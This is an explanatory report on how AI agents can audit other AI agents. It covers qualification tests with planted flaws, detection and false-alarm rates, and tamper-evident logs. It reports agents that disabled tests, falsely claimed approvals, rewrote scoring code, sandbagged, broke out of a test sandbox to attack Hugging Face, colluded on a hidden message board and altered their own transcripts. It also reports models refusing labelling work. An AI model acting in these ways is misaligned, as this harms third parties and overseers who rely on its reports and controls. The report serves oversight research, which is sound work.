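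The correlation between judges' votes can fall while a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a group of judges with a known bias supported the wrong answer in more cases. The measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority became less reliable.

An auditor should therefore run the whole panel on known violations and count how many no member catches. If at least one member catches each of 300 violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the panel misses less than about 1% of violations like those in the test. The panel could still miss kinds of violations that nobody thought to include.

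### Agents that check less when they work in teams

The formulas assume that each agent tries as hard in a panel as it would alone, but agents that divide up a task may try less hard. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and keeping costs down. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but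 1 to 5 points for two other models.

More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that works safely alone, or in a team on one task, will work safely in a team on a different task.

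Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to someone else to act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Some blamed another agent's part of the work or explained the harm away. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. A Claude model classified the behaviours, so its errors could have affected the results.

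Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Adding the safety lead led the team to test and fix more, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the task.

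These teams were building software, and all of them used Claude, so the size of the effect in an audit is unknown. But a similar failure could occur if an auditor divided 29,000 transcripts among 50 agents. One agent might see a password being copied and another might see it being used, and each might assume that another agent was responsible for finding the rest. One agent should be responsible for the overall conclusion and be able to reopen any batch. If the auditor wants independent opinions, the agents should read the same transcripts separately, without seeing one another's verdicts.

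### Choosing the second reviewer

An auditor who already has one agent could add another from the same family, one from a different family, a fixed program or a person.

Another agent from the same model family is the weakest choice, though it can correct random errors. Pavlíček and colleagues asked one small model to judge each of 300 claims five times, with the evidence in a different order each time. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading. But repeated readings cannot correct an error that the model makes every time.

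An agent from a different model family is a better default than one from the same family, mainly because it avoids much of the self-preference that a related judge may have. The auditor should choose the second agent by its results on known violations, since the developer's name is a poor guide to which errors two models share. The most useful candidate catches violations that the current agent misses, even if it is less accurate overall.

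A fixed program is best for any violation that the auditor can define exactly, such as a known password appearing in an outgoing message. It shares no training with the monitor and gives the same answer every time. It can still fail alongside the monitor if both read the same incomplete logs, or if its author and the monitor's developer misunderstood the rule in the same way. It will also miss anything its author didn't anticipate, such as an agent that encodes the password before sending it.

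A person is the best addition where the rule requires judgement, for instance about whether an agent should have known that it lacked permission. People find some of the same cases hard, but they don't share the models' training. Someone who reads only what the agents flagged can remove false alarms but can't find a violation that all of them missed, so the person must also read some transcripts that every agent passed, starting with those where a violation would do the most damage.

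## Testing whether an agent is competent to audit

An auditor choosing between agents needs to know how many violations each one recognises, because the accreditation rules set no minimum. The most direct way to find out is to plant known flaws in the material and see whether each agent finds them.

### How a qualification test works

The tester, which could be an accreditation body or the audit firm itself, first lists the faults that would matter most in the coming audit. For the monitor in the running example, these might include copying credentials, sending data outside the company and switching off a log.

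Real misbehaviour is a good source of further entries. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. A tester relying on imagination might not have thought of the false approval.

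Next, the tester plants the faults. She can edit a real transcript, which takes little effort but may leave inconsistencies that reveal the edit. Or she can have an agent commit the violation in an isolated copy of the developer's system, which takes more effort but produces a more natural record. She can reuse the transcripts from either method to test the monitor later.

The test also needs harmless transcripts, including some that closely resemble violations. If one transcript shows an agent using a password without permission, another should show an agent using the same password with permission. Otherwise an auditing agent could get a perfect score by flagging every transcript that mentions a password.

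The proportion of violations in a test also matters, at least for human readers. In an essay on vigilance, Voss recounts a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers searched the same images for targets that were sometimes common and sometimes rare. They missed about 7% of the common targets and at least 30% of the rare ones, even when the researchers had warned them about the effect. Someone who does well on a test in which half the transcripts contain violations could therefore do much worse on real logs with fewer violations.

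An agent that starts a new session for each transcript should be less vulnerable to this effect because it can't learn how rare violations are. If the agent will read hundreds of transcripts in one session during the audit, it might still be vulnerable, so the tester should include at least one long session with very few violations.

The agent must not have access to the answers. The tester should keep the test set off the internet, so that developers don't train on it, and should not tell the agent how many violations to expect. Whoever writes the agent's instructions should develop them on cases that are not in the test set. Anthropic acknowledged this kind of problem with an auditing agent it built in 2025, which it had developed and tested in the same environment.

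The tester then reports the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together, because an agent could catch every violation by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. If the agent gives each transcript a suspicion score, the auditor can choose the score above which transcripts are flagged. Lowering that threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

The tester should report results separately for each kind of violation. If a tenth of the planted flaws are false approvals, an agent could miss all of these and still score 90%. The tester should also report refusals.

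The tester has to repeat the test whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change. This is easier with agents than with people because, as Anthropic points out, human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, whereas a tester can restart an agent from the same state as often as she likes. But a developer that hosts the agent may see the test cases, so the tester should hold some back and replace the others from time to time.

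### How many planted flaws the test needs

An agent, like the monitor, needs a perfect score on at least 29 known violations to support a claim of 90% detection. The number comes from the chance that an agent with a rate of exactly 90% catches n independent planted flaws in a row, which must be no more than 5% for 95% confidence:

**0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4**

Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because even an agent that catches 95% of violations would fail the test more than three-quarters of the time. With a larger test, the tester can allow a few misses without lowering the standard.

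| Planted flaws | Misses allowed | Chance that a 90% agent passes | Chance that a 95% agent passes | Chance that a 98% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 47% | 93% |

These figures assume that the cases are independent, but a tester can easily write cases that aren't. If the tester writes one credential theft and makes 29 versions of it with different file names, an agent that misses one will probably miss most of the others. The formula for the effective number of reviewers in a panel also works for test cases. With a correlation of only 0.2 between the agent's misses, 29 cases are equivalent to 29 ÷ 6.6, or about 4, independent ones.

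A tester who wants the same assurance for each of five kinds of violation needs at least 145 planted flaws. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, an agent has to clear 299 harmless transcripts without a false alarm. For a rate below 0.1%, it has to clear 2,995. Harmless transcripts are plentiful, but someone has to confirm that they are harmless, which would take about 250 hours for 2,995 transcripts at five minutes each.

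### Detection rates on labelled transcripts

The published test closest to this design uses MALT, a METR dataset of transcripts of frontier models attempting software and research tasks. In October 2025, METR had human reviewers label some of the transcripts for misbehaviour and measured how well AI models could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

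At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides how capable it is. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

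If GPT-5, a 2025 model, already catches 98% of the reward hacking, the test can hardly show whether newer models are better at finding it. Some of the cases are also fairly easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading its work, and rewrote the scoring function so that every answer would pass. It described the plan in its reasoning text, and every model that Hall and Thompson tested flagged it. An auditing agent might do worse if it saw only the actions, or a transcript in which the cheating agent did not state its aims. The tested models missed some subtler cases.

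The sandbagging result depends on staged behaviour. Researchers typically tell a model to sabotage a task and then remove traces of that instruction from its reasoning text. An agent that caught 80% of these cases might catch a higher or lower share of cases where a model sandbags without being told to.

Human labels are also imperfect. If an agent flags a real violation that the reviewers missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. Newer models may also have seen some of the transcripts in training, because METR described the dataset publicly a year before the new test. Live investigations are harder still. After one this summer, METR warned that its analysis agents may have made errors that nobody caught.

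Hall and Thompson also tested the models on a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for ordinary users. Overall, they concluded that the models they could test don't seem suitable where an auditor must catch nearly every case, because catching the last few brings too many false alarms. They considered the models extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, so two in five flags are real.

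Two of the models that Hall and Thompson wanted to test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have got them to do the task, but kept close to METR's original instructions so that the results would be comparable. An agent that refuses the task in a qualification test has failed under the instructions it was given, however capable it is. If it passes with different wording, it has qualified only with that wording, and the auditor needs to use the same wording in the audit.

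### What a 5% false-alarm rate does when violations are rare

An agent with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would still raise mostly false alarms in the running example, which has only 100 violations in 100,000 transcripts. It would flag 80 of the violations and 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 harmless transcripts, so only 1.6% of its 5,075 flags would be real.

The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Zhang found severe cases of evading a monitor in about 2% of sessions and of overstating success in about another 2%. If 2% of the 100,000 transcripts contained violations, the same agent would flag 1,600 real cases and 4,900 harmless ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be real. An agent may therefore be practical for finding overstated success but impractical for finding a rarer behaviour such as credential theft, even if it recognises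 both equally well.

An agent can save a lot of work even if 98.4% of its flags are false. At five minutes per transcript, a person could check all 5,075 flags in about 420 hours and find 80 violations. Finding 80 by reading transcripts at random would take about 6,700 hours.

Keeping the human reviewer attentive would be difficult, because they would have to dismiss about 62 false alarms for every real violation. Voss reports that between 85% and 99% of alarms from clinical monitors are false or need no action, and that nurses stop responding to them. The agent in the example is near the top of that range, so a human reviewer could easily dismiss real violations along with the false alarms. Auditors can check for this by planting flaws in the reviewer's queue, as they would for an agent.

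The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the flags to be real. Raising the threshold for flagging a transcript would reduce false alarms, but the agent would then miss more than 20 of the 100 violations.

### Estimating how common violations are

An auditor may only need to know how many violations there are, without finding each one. The share of transcripts that the agent flags contains the answer, mixed with false alarms:

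**Flag rate = detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)**

Prevalence is the share of transcripts that contain a violation. Rearranging gives a formula that epidemiologists also use to correct for errors in diagnostic tests:

**Prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

In the running example, the flag rate is 5.075%, so the estimate is (5.075 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 0.1%. The estimate is exactly right only because the auditor knows both error rates exactly.

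Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 5.1% but the auditor still believes it is 5%. The agent flags about 5.175% of transcripts. The formula gives an estimate of 0.23%, so the auditor reports 233 violations instead of 100. If the true false-alarm rate is 4.9%, the estimate is below zero.

Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, at 95% confidence, would take about 182,000 harmless transcripts, more than the monitor reads in a month. The formula is therefore useless for violations this rare unless the agent raises far fewer false alarms.

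This way of measuring prevalence works much better for common behaviour. If 2% of transcripts contained violations, the same mistake about the false-alarm rate would give an estimate of 2.1%. Hall and Thompson's optimism about it is reasonable for behaviour as common as what Zhang found, but not for violations that occur once in a thousand transcripts.

When violations are rare, the auditor can avoid relying on the false-alarm rate by having a person check a random sample of the flags. A person checking 1,000 of the 5,075 flags would expect to find about 16 real violations, which implies about 80 among all the flags. Dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives an estimate of 100 violations in total. The sampling error is large, with a plausible range of about 50 to 150, but the check takes only 83 hours. The estimate still depends on the detection rate, which has to be measured using planted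 flaws that resemble the real violations.

### Agents that search for unspecified faults

Labelling a transcript is easier than finding a fault that nobody has described. In July 2025, Anthropic tested agents on the harder task by planting unwanted behaviours in language models and having the agents look for them.

The first agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The agent found the goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

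A second agent built tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model to look for concerning behaviour, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. One reader of the announcement objected that the agents had missed some of the most dangerous behaviours, including deliberately poor research and code written only to pass particular tests.

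In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess when questioned. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

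The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many fragments of text, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned to hide. Tools for examining the models' internal workings helped less, and one intended to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

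The agent might well do better with a stronger model than Haiku 4.5. But its scores also overstate its usefulness in an audit, because wrong guesses carry no penalty. An auditor who reports one real fault and nine that don't exist has not done a good job. *AuditBench* measures detection but has no comparable measure of false alarms, and a qualification test should report both.

The results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A tester who plants faults by the method that is easiest to detect could therefore judge an agent competent when it would miss better-hidden faults. It is unclear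 which method produces faults more like those that develop by accident in real models.

The agent's tools also affected which faults it found, a difference that an average score would have hidden. When it could read the results of a separate automated investigation, it recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60 with chat alone.

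Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't pick out the useful results or draw the right conclusion from them. An accreditor should therefore test the agent together with the tools and instructions it will use in the audit, rather than only approving each part separately.

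### How often human auditors fall short

An imperfect agent can be a reasonable choice if human auditors also make many mistakes. The best-known evidence on human performance comes from the PCAOB's inspections of US audit firms. The most serious category of inspection finding, a Part I.A deficiency, generally means that the firm signed an opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it.

Flook, in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reports the 2025 inspection results, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. Among the four largest firms, Deloitte and EY each had a deficiency rate of 5%, PwC had 9% and KPMG had 13%. The next two firms did much worse. The PCAOB also gives a 2024 rate across all the firms it inspected, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) covers audits of brokerage firms.

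| Audits inspected | Year of inspection | Share found deficient |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms | 2023 | 26% |
| Four largest firms | 2024 | 20% |
| Four largest firms | 2025 | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 2025 | 33% |
| BDO | 2025 | 34% |
| All inspected firms | 2024 | 39% |
| Audits of brokerage firms | 2025 | 66% |

The sharp fall in the largest firms' rate may not be due only to better audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that improvement would normally slow as the rate approached zero, but here it accelerated. Less thorough inspections would also lower the rate, and the published percentages are consistent with either explanation.

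The samples for each firm are also small. The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in 3 of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed and 8 of the 64 KPMG audits. Even if inspectors had chosen the audits at random, Deloitte's true deficiency rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. But inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the results don't describe a typical audit.

A deficiency rate measures how often inspectors found that auditors had collected too little evidence, not the share of faults that auditors missed. The PCAOB states that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially wrong. An auditor can collect too little evidence and still reach the right conclusion, or collect plenty and overlook a fraud. KPMG's 13% deficiency rate therefore doesn't show that its human auditors are better than an agent that misses 20% of sandbagging.

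The back-checks in the Gujarat experiment came closer to measuring missed faults, but most of the errors there seem to have come from the auditors' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

A fair comparison would give human auditors and agents the same transcripts with the same planted flaws. MALT can't provide one because its answer key consists of human reviewers' judgments, which are counted as correct by definition. Until someone runs this comparison, we won't know whether replacing a human reader with an agent would raise or lower the number of missed violations. The inspection results show that qualifications and long experience don't guarantee adequate work, which is a reason to test human auditors with planted flaws too.

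### Judgements that planted flaws don't measure

An audit also involves decisions that can't simply be scored against an answer key. The auditor has to decide whether a 90% detection rate is adequate, which depends on how much damage the missed 10% could do and whether another control would stop it. The auditor also has to notice when a control is missing and when the developer's test cases are too easy to support its claim.

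Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at this kind of judgement than at tasks with checkable answers. In November 2026, METR published an update on AI capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

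These tasks loosely resemble parts of an audit. Designing an evaluation is like choosing what to test, and scoring an argument is like judging whether a developer's safety case is convincing. But an evaluation that METR finds unhelpful for its research might still expose a faulty monitor, and experts disagree more about philosophical arguments than about many controls.

The poor evaluation designs are consistent with Anthropic's finding that its agent built working tests in 88% of runs, because Anthropic's researchers had already made the most important choice by telling the agent which behaviour to measure. In an audit, an agent might build a good test for credential theft but fail to realise that the audit should also cover false approvals.

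Newsroom America gives a possible reason for the gap between coding and judgement. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model wherever a program can check its answers, but this is harder where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. A program can check whether an agent recognises known violations, but years may pass before a serious failure shows that the agent was wrong to judge a control adequate. Progress on labelled transcripts may therefore be weak evidence of progress in judging adequacy.

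Testers could still cover part of this by planting flaws in documents. They could write a safety argument that leaves out an obvious route for stealing credentials, or remove a month of logs, and see whether the agent notices. They could also vary the harm a missed violation would cause and check whether the agent judges the same detection rate differently. For cases without a clear answer, several experienced auditors could judge the control separately, and testers could compare how much the agent disagrees with them to how much they disagree with one another.

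No published test appears to measure whether auditing agents have these skills, or whether they can interview an engineer and recognise an evasive answer. An accreditor could reasonably qualify an agent today to search transcripts for credential theft if the agent passed tests on enough realistic cases. Passing those tests would not qualify the agent to decide what the audit should cover or whether the monitor is good enough.

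## Collecting evidence with agents

An agent's report is harder to check in an audit than in a qualification test, where the tester has prepared the transcripts and knows what is in them. In an audit, the agent works from whatever records the auditee hands over, and the auditor usually can't read enough of them to know whether the report is right. The best-documented case of agents collecting evidence on this scale is an investigation published in August 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

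### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week later and then asked METR and Redwood for an analysis.

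Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

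This was an incident investigation. Unlike a certification audit, it did not measure OpenAI against a standard or grant a certificate. The investigators answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including questions about the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and the agents' efforts to conceal their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The agreed period ended on 13 July, but the agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after that date.

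Still, the investigators did the same kind of fieldwork as an auditor. The table shows what they had to work with.

| Resource | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days, over three visits |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' full reasoning text |
| Message board | A copy of 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
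| Analysis model | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free API credits (paid access to OpenAI's models) |
| Not available | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, and the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the other 5%. The investigators therefore used the auditee's model, on the auditee's servers and at the auditee's expense, to study agents that included copies of that model.

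OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the terms of the engagement, and they say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls during editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

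### What the analysis agents got wrong

When the investigators gave an analysis agent a question, it often divided the work among a large tree of sub-agents before returning a written report. They also ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

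Some of the resulting errors were basic. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators asked a third to look for anything interesting, and it made many claims that did not hold up when checked, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

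Such errors were hard to catch because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often difficult to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but checking a claim meant understanding a fragment of a very long transcript, so they had to take much of the analysis on trust. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

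A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, a weakness researchers have also studied in controlled experiments. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

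Wijk and colleagues therefore warn that their account may be too charitable about the agents' motives and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misreported on purpose. The model had knowingly taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that worked together against the rules might have made it more inclined to do the same. The investigators noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have noticed any. The experiments in which models protected one another from shutdown suggest this worry is reasonable, although they don't show that the model deliberately misreported here.

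The investigators reply that the work would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. A rough calculation supports this. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was two million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts contained about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 working years to read at 250 words a minute.

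This is a good reason to use agents for the search but a weaker one to rely on their summaries, since Wijk and colleagues also think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written a more useful account. That reason also doesn't explain the choice of model, because another developer's model, or one that anyone can download, could have read just as fast.

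An auditor who collects evidence with agents should check five things before relying on it: whether the records are complete, whether the agents finished reading them, who could have altered them, whether each cited passage exists, and whether a second pass gives the same result. The order matters because each check assumes that the earlier ones succeeded. For instance, a quotation that matches the record word for word proves little if someone has altered the record.

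### Completeness of the records

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during their first visit. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This is a sensible way to find what was responsible quickly, but it can't show how much relevant evidence the search missed.

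Each message an agent posted appeared both on the message board and in that agent's own transcript. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search for the transcript each one came from. It found the transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face.

Three out of a sample of 15 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for messages that the search had missed, it estimated that the investigators had been working with roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

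The investigators had already asked for broader data after the first visit, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI initially chose that option because collecting everything would take too long. After the test measured the gap, OpenAI assembled a larger set and invited them back. The new transcripts came from a simple search for any mention of the message board, a method the investigators could understand and check.

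When they repeated the test on the full set, the results were much better.

| Result for 100 random messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Traced to the exact action that posted the message | 93 |
| Traced to an agent or its program, but not to the exact action | 6 |
| Not traced | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude from this that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of it. The first figure is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because with one miss in 100, the lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 95%. For the transcripts, which captured 93 out of 100, the same method gives a lower bound of about 87%. Both figures also depend on the accuracy of the analysis agent that did the tracing.

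The investigators needed the missing data to discover that agents had altered some of their own transcripts. They didn't have the fuller set until their third visit, so their report would have left this out if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. Anthropic's first search for break-ins in its own transcripts had missed an incident because it also lacked some of the data.

Auditors can run the same kind of test wherever two systems record the same event. In the running example, the developer hands over 100,000 transcripts and says the set is complete. The auditor could draw 100 events from a separate record, such as the network log or the bills for computing time, and look for the matching transcripts. If all 100 turn up, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of transcripts are missing.

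That would be enough to rule out a large accidental gap, but 3% of 100,000 transcripts is 3,000, more than enough to hide all 100 violations. An auditor who suspects deliberate removal should therefore check every event of the riskiest kinds, such as each use of a sensitive password, as well as a random sample.

The test also covers only activity that appears in the separate record. The agents in the OpenAI incident sometimes communicated through other channels, including files on outside services. Scans of the transcripts suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages, but no sample from the main board could have revealed those messages.

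### Whether the reading finished

Even when the records are complete, an agent can miss evidence if it reads only part of them. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software has to split long transcripts, and a tool that fetches records may cut them off at a fixed size without warning.

Ghanem and Al-Bander report that Certisyn, a provider of verification infrastructure, recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might not have read the whole page. In 74 of these cases, the software had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. The other eight were compressed files that the limit had also cut short.

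The software could have calculated a correct digital fingerprint for each of these pages and signed it, which would have exposed any later tampering. But the record would still have covered only the beginning of the page. The figures come from a company describing its own product, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. Checking for identical record lengths is a way to spot it, because dozens of records with exactly the same length are unlikely to be a coincidence.

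If the same share of the 29,000 transcripts in the running example exceeded a tool's limit, the auditing agent would see only the beginning of about 700 of them. These would be the longest transcripts, in which the agents under audit took the most actions and so had the most opportunities to break a rule. If the auditing agent found nothing wrong in the beginning of a transcript, it might well report the whole transcript as harmless.

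As a remedy, Ghanem and Al-Bander, following Certisyn, propose attaching a declared scope to every key record, meaning every record on which the audit's conclusion depends. The scope covers whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what the reader left out, with a reason for each kind of exclusion. A record without one can support conclusions only about the part that someone read. The final report should also give the share of key records that have a declared scope.

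Wijk and colleagues disclosed most of this information in their own way. Put into the proposed form, the declared scope for their transcripts would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Did the reading finish? | The twelve searches covered all the text supplied, but most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity and some ended early |
| Population | ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board, plus an overlapping set that OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in |
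| Exclusions | Events after 13 July, which the agreement put out of scope; activity lost when an agent's computing environment reset; agents that left no sign of using the board or taking part in the break-in |

It would be useful to add how much of the analysis people had read. The searches covered every transcript, but the investigators read only part of what the analysis agents wrote about the transcripts. A finding of "no evidence of X" is weaker if nobody had time to read most of the report on X.

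Checking that an agent has read everything is easier than checking its judgement. The auditor's software can compare the number of pieces each transcript was cut into with the number the agent processed, and flag any difference. A count might also have exposed the draft chart that left out a large amount of data. The agent shouldn't do the counting, because an agent that skipped half of a file may mistakenly report that it read the whole file.

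### Who could have altered the record

About 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained entries that the agents had altered. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents wanted to deceive human readers. But the search missed some cases that the investigators knew about, so the true share is probably higher. The investigators also couldn't rule out more skilful alterations, which would be harder to see.

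How far an auditor can trust a record depends on who could have changed it. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish four levels of protection.

| Level | Type of record | Tampering it should reveal | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own report | None | The system can report whatever it likes |
| 1 | Logs kept by the provider | Edits by the agent | The operator or provider can rewrite them |
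| 2 | Signed logs with an outside witness | Later edits by anyone, including the provider | The provider can enter false records at the start |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware | False records entered at the start | Someone may break the hardware's protection |

A level 2 log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if even one character of the data changes. The logging software signs each entry and calculates its hash, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. It sends this final hash to an outside witness, who keeps a copy.

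If someone later edits or deletes an entry, the final hash will no longer match the witness's copy. The auditor doesn't need the whole log to confirm that an entry belongs to it. About 20 hashes are enough for a log with a million entries. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to check the certificates that identify websites.

At level 3, a processor runs the logging program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor calculates a hash of the program's code and signs it with a key built into the chip. The auditor compares this hash with that of the published code to check that the expected program produced the records. A match doesn't show that the program behaved correctly, and researchers have broken protections of this kind. Methods for proving mathematically that a particular model produced an output aren't yet practical for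 frontier models.

The auditor should compare hashes rather than a simpler measure such as file size. In Certisyn's data, 294 of the 298 pages that changed between two readings stayed the same length.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's evidence by its least protected key record. A company can't compensate for an unprotected log by storing everything else on special hardware, because anyone trying to mislead the auditor would change that log. In their model, an auditor who has only the provider's logs never finds out that an operator rewrote them, however independent the auditor is. This result follows from the model's assumptions rather than from measurement, but it's hard to see how such an auditor could find out unless another record contradicted the logs.

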